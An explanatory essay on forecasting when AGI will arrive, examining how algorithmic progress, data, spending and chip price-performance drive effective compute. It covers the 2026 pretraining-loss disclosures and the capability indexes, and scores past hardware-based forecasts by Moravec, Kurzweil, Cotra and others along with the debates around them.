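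Over six years, newer data cut the computing needed 12.0-fold, and newer models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Data account for roughly two-thirds of that total on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

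| Study | What it measured | Fall in computing or cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model, without hardware gains | About 3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |

Patel and Han doubt that their split between data and models holds for the largest models. A small model can't store much, so poor text wastes its capacity, while a large one can take in nearly everything. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times, which works less well. Moreover, many improvements to models are meant to keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory, not to save computing, so an experiment with small runs doesn't measure their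 benefit.

If data do matter this much, a forecast depends partly on whether the supply will last. Filtering can't keep improving a fixed collection of text forever. Developers also train models on text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. However, they note that automated researchers could test improvements to data by training models on different collections, so this kind of progress might speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

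### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) investigates where the gains in language models came from. By Ho and colleagues' method, training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models got. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Others described in earlier research explained less than another tenfold, so together they explained less than a 100-fold gain.

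Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage is modest in small training runs and grows with scale. When the researchers extrapolated to large runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that two methods are equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and that above this point the new one is more efficient by a factor of

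gain = (C / 10¹⁵)^0.2

where C is the training compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the gain is tenfold, and at 10²⁵ it is a hundredfold. Now suppose that a developer moves from the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵:

- The extra computing alone is worth 5 orders of magnitude.
- The new method alone, tested at 10²⁰ FLOP, is worth 1.
- Together they are worth 7, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method matches 10²⁷ with the old one.

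The missing order of magnitude appears only when a developer has both better software and more hardware. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress in small runs and multiplies it by hardware growth will therefore underestimate the total. But the rate measured in large, growing runs would be too high for a forecast in which runs stop growing.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that algorithmic progress could become much slower once developers can't increase training compute, if much of that progress comes from methods that only work at new scales. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sees "no foreseeable bottlenecks," which Davidson counts as evidence against such a slowdown. He still considers limits on computing plausible.

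### How small a share the chips have

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and Davidson used it for his forecast. For example, if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the gain by 2026 is 3⁶, or 729. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is how much compute it would have taken to train an equally good model with the algorithms of 2020.

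With the earlier rates for spending and price-performance, and threefold algorithmic progress, the growth of effective compute divides as follows:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.5 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 | 0.48 | 40% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.49 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Total | 15.6 | 1.19 | 100% |

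The chips' share of the growth rises to 17 percent with Patel and Han's slower rate of algorithmic progress and falls to 12 percent with the top of Ho and colleagues' range. At the total rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in two and a half years, and better chips contribute a factor of less than three. Improvements in price-performance alone would take 17 years to produce the same thousandfold growth.

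Algorithmic progress brings a forecast forward, but by how much depends on whether that progress continues after spending stops growing. With a gap of 7 orders of magnitude and budgets that grow for four more years, the wait at the rates in the table is about 28 years without algorithmic progress. If methods improve threefold a year throughout, the wait falls to between seven and eight years. If they improve only while budgets are growing, it is about 17 years. For a gap this large, uncertainty about whether algorithmic progress depends on growing budgets therefore changes the forecast by roughly a decade.

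The division between spending and algorithms is also less certain than the table suggests, because outsiders usually have to estimate how much training compute a model used. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far below outside estimates. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at its rated speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, or a few times that at realistic speeds.

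Most of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter must therefore have gone to uses such as experiments and serving customers, rather than to the final training runs of released models. If outsiders have also overestimated the training compute of other leading models, algorithms account for more of the recent progress than the table indicates.

### From effective compute to ability

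Effective compute helps forecast when AGI will arrive only if it predicts what models can do. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, provide the best reason to think it does.

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. As it reads, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one-half, and 1.39 if that probability were always one-quarter.

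In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one of the best-known scaling laws:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.937. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps multiplying the computing by ten, divided equally between a larger model and more data:

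| Training compute | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.937 | |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If effective compute grew by the same factor every year, the loss should therefore fall by a little less each year.

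A scaling law predicts loss, and a forecaster wants to know about abilities. Epoch AI measures these with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Indexes like this rest on a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. In a similar index that Epoch AI built for mathematics, the chance of a correct answer is

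1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73 percent of the time. (Epoch AI then rescales these units to match the main index.) The scale puts models in order, but a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

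From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year.

Epoch AI tested for this break in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't clearly show a single break. Another Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

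The three measures also focus heavily on programming and mathematics. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for getting tasks right, because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores for it, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change.

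AI models can become much more capable with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's scores are 129 and 147, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. At 6 points a year, either gap would represent at least three years' progress, but the models came out 11 months apart.

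A forecaster who extended the trend in effective compute from early 2024 would not have foreseen the change from GPT-4o to o3. The formula can account for that change only after the fact, by counting reinforcement learning as one more algorithmic gain. On the rates above, three years of growth in effective compute is about 3.6 orders of magnitude, so the change would have to count as a gain of about 4,000-fold, or about 20,000-fold with Anthropic's scores.

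### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

Companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI did so for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses over time. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

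The steepness depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times. But any figure in that range conflicts with steady growth in effective compute, which should have made loss fall more and more slowly.

One explanation is that research has sped up, partly because AI now does some of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027.

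In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the record has a more ordinary cause. gw thinks OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the loss fell suddenly because OpenAI, having solved its problems, could apply all the methods it had developed in the meantime, along with a large stock of computing that it had not been able to use. gw considers this the default explanation unless another proves better.

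The earlier part of the record fits gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If some of the progress of 2026 belongs to earlier years, the fair comparison is with an average rate. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.16 on METR's two lines, or 0.057 a year. That is still well above 0.022, but about a third of the rate a forecaster would get by extending the latest line.

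Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling. The heights of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies tested their models on different text.

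Some of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen code to test on. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. That change could make the early trend look flatter or steeper than it was, but could not cause a break in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact.

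OpenAI plotted its losses by date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful addition for a forecaster. If the new models used far more compute than the old ones, they might lie close to an ordinary scaling law, and the break would come mainly from larger training runs. If they used only a little more, OpenAI must have found much better methods or data.

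### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

Pachocki had published the losses to propose that companies use them to set shared limits on AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped establish scaling laws in 2020, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, so it misses much of what makes models capable.

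Faisal reports the cases that Kaplan uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model will be able to do, not the most. This conclusion also supports his side of a dispute about regulation, in which he opposes a limit based on loss alone. But the scores are hard to dismiss, and Epoch AI's separate figures rank the four OpenAI models in the same order.

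It is also unclear why the sudden fall in loss did not appear in the indexes. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one by METR shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a research note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so a company can raise its scores by improving either ability, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two.

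Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's best score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points might come from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction, while in 2026 the split might be 4 and 10. The index would rise in a straight line through both years, but the loss record would show a sharp break between them. This would reconcile the two records, but it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and the researchers present it only as a hypothesis.

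The index can also hide changes by combining companies. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the best scores by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast. Because the two companies sped up at different times, the pace of the best overall score did not double twice.

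Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR judged Anthropic to be making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. They now expect that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

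nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is instead the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had enjoyed a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The two readings give different forecasts. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, whereas AI that does more of the research with each generation should keep raising it. The scores up to late 2026 cover too short a period since Anthropic's change to tell a higher constant rate from a rising one.

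## Test the method against past forecasts

A hardware-based forecast contains two predictions, that computers will reach a certain speed or price by some date and that machine intelligence will arrive then or after a lag. The first can be right and the second wrong, so they need separate scores. Most hardware predictions can be checked against prices and specifications. Scoring the predictions about intelligence requires a standard for judging what AI can do now.

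### What AI can do in December 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 percent.

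AI has advanced further in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

This is not yet AGI by the RAND definition, which covers most economically valuable work. The best agent still fails on more than half of the index's projects, and the index leaves out physical work. It also isn't transformative AI as Cotra described it, with the world economy growing about 30 percent a year. Axios reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

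Forecasts that put human-level AI before now were therefore wrong, and those with later dates remain open:

| Forecast | Hardware prediction | Result | Machine intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million before 2010 | Right | About 2010, as usually reported | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Right on speed, wrong on memory | Humanlike robots possible before 2050 | Open |
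| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2008 | 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023 | About 100 times too high | 2029 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in budgets and in computing per dollar | Fairly close | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Open, median probably too late |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | At most about 100 times more computing per dollar in 15 years | Open | 0.4% by 2043 | Open |

Several older forecast dates have also passed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century, and Moravec's 1976 essay pointed to about 1986. Vinge's main forecast of thirty years ended in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, within the range of dates he gave. However, human-level AI had not arrived by 2018, the end of the extra decade he allowed.

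### Moravec's hardware and his dates

The date of 2010 comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, but people disagree about what he predicted. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presents it as a forecast of human-level AI. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano quotes the passage he thinks this comes from, which is about hardware. It says that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, points to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years," which would mean 2028 and leave the forecast still open.

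The hardware part of the forecast did well on either reading. By 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. Personal computers also reached that speed early. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, released in 2020 for $699, does about 30 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications.

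His 1998 prediction set a target ten times as high, because he had raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a card for video games, launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Its 21,760 arithmetic units can each do two operations per clock cycle, at 2.41 billion cycles a second, for a total of 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, the card to compare is the $999 RTX 5080, which reaches a little over half of the target.

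A graphics card is not a whole computer, and real programs rarely run at its rated speed. Even so, Moravec's target was about a million times faster than the expensive workstations of the mid-1990s, and his forecast was off by a factor of about two after 27 years.

Moravec was much less accurate about memory. He thought the same machine would need 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less. He had noticed computers usually came with about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions a second, and he expected customers to maintain that ratio by spending on whichever they lacked. But he also mentioned that specialized audio and video processors were an exception, with far more speed than memory. AI came to run mainly on graphics chips, which are processors of this kind.

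In his 2004 account, Moravec also explains how his estimates had changed over thirty years:

| Period | Operations a second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
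| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's revised date was about 45 years later than his original one, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his estimate for the brain adds only ten years. Reducing the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000, a factor of three million, adds another 32. He had hoped for a project like the Apollo program but gave up on it when nobody offered the money. In the 2020s companies began to spend on that scale, so his assumption about budgets was wrong again, this time because it was too low.

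Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain more than twenty years ago and his 1998 estimate soon afterwards. If he was right about how much computing a mind needs, claim (c), that hardware sets the date, fails unless the forecaster adds a lag of at least two decades between sufficient hardware and AI. Otherwise, matching his estimates was no reason to expect AI.

### Kurzweil's date and the skeptics' odds

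Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 machine would perform 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He was too optimistic because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. The RTX 5090, released two years after his date, falls short of that speed by a factor of about 95. Counting lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If price-performance grows by 32 to 49 percent a year, the $1,000 machine will arrive between about 2037 and 2041.

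His date for human-level AI, 2029, could still turn out to be right. But developers rent or build data centers that cost billions, a possibility his calculation left out, so success by then wouldn't depend on ordinary people being able to buy a brain's worth of computing for $1,000. A correct date would therefore be weak evidence for his method.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got their very low probability by multiplying ten others. These include a 60 percent chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, a 40 percent chance that AI learns faster than people do, and a 60 percent chance that good, cheap robots exist. Others cover wars, regulation, pandemics and economic depressions. The lowest is a 16 percent chance that running enough AI to do one person's work costs less than $25 an hour.

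Hardware accounts for only part of the result. If low running costs were certain, the combined probability would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. If producing enough chips and electricity were also certain, rather than 46 percent likely, it would rise to 5.4 percent. Much of the rest comes from the definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and at scale by 2043. An AI that could do every office job but had no usable robot body would not count.

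Their hardware assumption still looks reasonable. A hundredfold improvement in 15 years is 36 percent a year, which is between the long-run rate of 32 percent and the recent rate of 49 percent. Their estimate of how much computing AGI needs looks more doubtful. At the prices they assumed, a machine with the brain's computing power would cost at least $250,000 an hour to run. AI agents sell for far less, and the best one already does 41 percent of the index's projects acceptably. Their range did include AGI needing 10,000 times less computing than the brain, so this evidence mainly supports the low end of that range and suggests that their 16 percent probability was too low. However, no single result before 2043 can refute a probability, and the remaining projects may be much harder.

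### How little a few hits prove

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a "surprisingly good track record." It mentions Moravec, Kurzweil and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who around 2000 also predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Their dates look good compared with what most people at the time would probably have predicted. The AI Futures Project now prefers to estimate the requirement for AGI by extrapolating AI's performance on benchmarks, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the older method's record.

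But people have made many predictions about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions were much like old ones that had already failed.

If 95 forecasters picked dates at random from a single century, about ten would land within five years of the true date. Those ten would later seem insightful, and people would remember them better than the other 85. Moravec also gave several dates over his career, which improved his chances of being roughly right at least once.

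Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the brain-based method a 10 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that a sound method's forecast would fall within five years of the truth half the time, and a worthless method's a tenth of the time. One forecast that accurate is then five times as likely if the method is sound, so it should raise the reader's confidence from 10 to about 36 percent. A second accurate forecast based on nearly the same numbers would add little evidence, because the two would tend to be right or wrong together.

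Moravec's success in forecasting hardware is better evidence, because he predicted a millionfold change and few guesses would have come that close. It supports extending hardware trends but not predicting intelligence from them, which no completed forecast has yet done correctly.

### What Biological Anchors got wrong

Cotra's report separated its assumptions clearly enough for others to check them one by one. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on his comparison.

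Both models were fairly close on budgets and computing per dollar, which required a roughly correct forecast of how fast companies would build data centers. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they projected to grow about 30 percent a year but which actually grew about 200 percent a year, or threefold. Overall, they projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

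The consequences are easy to calculate. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was near 10³⁵, which leaves 12 orders of magnitude to cross. A growth factor of 3.6 is 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and 12 divided by 0.56 is about 22 years. A factor of 10.7 is 1.03 orders of magnitude, which gives about 12 years. Correcting one mistake at a time shows which mattered more:

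| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As in the two models | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting 22 years from 2020 gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median of 2052. Her date is later because, in her model, budgets grow more slowly after the first few years and algorithms eventually stop improving. The corrected figure of 12 years gives 2032 if current trends continue, but this is not a new median, because it would need similar adjustments if spending slows.

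Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress than they had found, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that the benchmark instead understated progress on the most advanced models, because their methods still had plenty of room to improve, while matching the 2012 network had become an easy task with few improvements left to find.

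Her slower rate explains only part of the error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, about 1.7-fold a year, crossing the 12 orders of magnitude would still have taken about 18 years.

Crox also put the new data into Davidson's model, which then gave a date of about 2030 for AI that could do all the economy's work. Correcting only the growth rates moved the date from 2040, in the version Crox used, to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox inferred the lower figure from his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. The evidence for that judgment is much weaker than the evidence for the growth rates.

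### Which anchors have models passed?

The anchors are harder to score than the growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the short-horizon anchor has been refuted, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training and can differ from the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards.

Comparing effective compute with each anchor is more direct. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 has about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. The table shows when such a model's successors would reach Cotra's median for each anchor if growth continued at 10.7-fold a year:

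| Anchor | Median requirement | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | Already passed |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 2031 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2032 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2038 |

Only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far. Models have used more training compute than its median estimate without transforming the economy. This counts against the anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5 percent of the weight and a wide range. The later dates are the least reliable because they depend on budgets growing for longer than they plausibly can.

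Astral Codex Ten also finds that the choice of anchors hardly affected the median. Using only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. The blog leaves open whether this reflects good judgment or luck.

### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, but studying the brain doesn't reveal how fast.

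He illustrates this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, so matching the brain's computation is no more meaningful than matching its power. People take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

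Cotra's model does let the computing requirement fall over time. Yudkowsky replies that a steady rate of improvement can't represent a new kind of method. If computing needs had halved every two to three years since 2006, a programmer using the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. He doubts anyone could, since researchers in 2006 didn't know how to train networks with many layers.

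The energy comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests. Supplying 20 watts has never limited AI, while programs in many fields have improved steadily with more computing, as Thompson and colleagues found. Computing is a better guide to future progress than energy because it has limited progress for decades. But he was right that knowledge was the hardest part to forecast, and the model made its biggest error there.

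His more specific expectations had mixed results:

- **Scaling up GPT.** He suspected that a GPT model enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. OpenAI's pretraining loss did stall after GPT-4, but it fell quickly in 2026, and reinforcement learning had already made models far more capable.
- **Mixture of experts.** This technique divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each token. Yudkowsky did not expect it to go anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading models now use it. He had added, however, that if it did work, it would be an example of how new methods cut the computing needed.
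- **The date.** He thought Cotra's median was too late, and most forecasters now agree. He expected either that existing methods would succeed sooner than she thought or that researchers would find a better kind of method before 2050. So far existing methods have done most of the work.

He also cites "Platt's law," a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. The rule fits only loosely. Cotra's median was 32 years away, but the date Moravec gave in 1976 was ten years away and the one Kurzweil gave in 2008 was 21 years away.

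### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered that most of the objection was to a claim the report didn't make. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. By then, someone might take that route or find a cheaper one. On this reading, the calculation gives a rough latest date, and new discoveries could only make it earlier. He had made the same case in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

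Yudkowsky replied that the expensive route sets a latest date only if it works, and that nobody knew whether a brain-sized network trained by existing methods would be intelligent. Karnofsky granted that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but thought something close to it was a strong contender, given decades of further research.

Karnofsky's side of this exchange has held up better so far. Deep learning kept improving with scale, and the model's main error made its date too late, as one would expect of an upper limit. But an upper limit doesn't show how soon AGI could come. Readers who planned around Cotra's median, or Karnofsky's of about 2060, would have expected far more time than now seems likely.

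He also defended Moravec, arguing that a 1988 forecast of a technology nobody knew how to build should be compared with the alternatives. Most people at the time assumed that human-level AI was nowhere close. That standard is fair for judging whether Moravec was worth listening to, but too weak for judging whether his calculation was sound, for the reasons Armstrong and Sotala's study makes clear.

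### Hardware as the main driver

In the most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended forecasters' attention to hardware. He argued that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. A good forecast should include computing, labor and time, but it should model computing most carefully because computing had changed most. The growth in computing also implied that AGI was especially likely in the years when developers were quickly increasing their budgets, and less likely per year once budgets stopped growing.

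The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy objected that researchers keep making discoveries even when their number stays the same, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

Shulman's conclusion has held up well. Training compute has contributed more than algorithms to the growth in effective compute since 2020, though mostly because companies spent more, not because chips got better. His advice to expect AGI during a rapid increase in spending was more useful than extrapolating Moore's law would have been. Kosoy's point matters because the quantity that contributes most to progress isn't always the one that forecasters misjudge most. Cotra misjudged algorithms most, even though training compute contributed most.

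### One or two numbers that decide the date

According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist argued more simply that Cotra's report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since almost any method would eventually work with enough computing power. He also said that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers.

He was wrong about which number would matter, because chips kept improving at about the rate Cotra expected and rising budgets made their exact pace less important. But he was right that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them, and he mentioned in passing the part that failed.

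About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, suggested a remedy. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and he objected that her model was overconfident because she had entered single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing. Under the model, dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely had less than a 10 percent chance.

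Using a range for the yearly gain from algorithms would have exposed the problem in 2020. Under the original assumptions about training compute, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year and 13 years if they improve 3-fold. This one input could therefore move the date by nine years, even without counting uncertainty about brains, budgets or chips.
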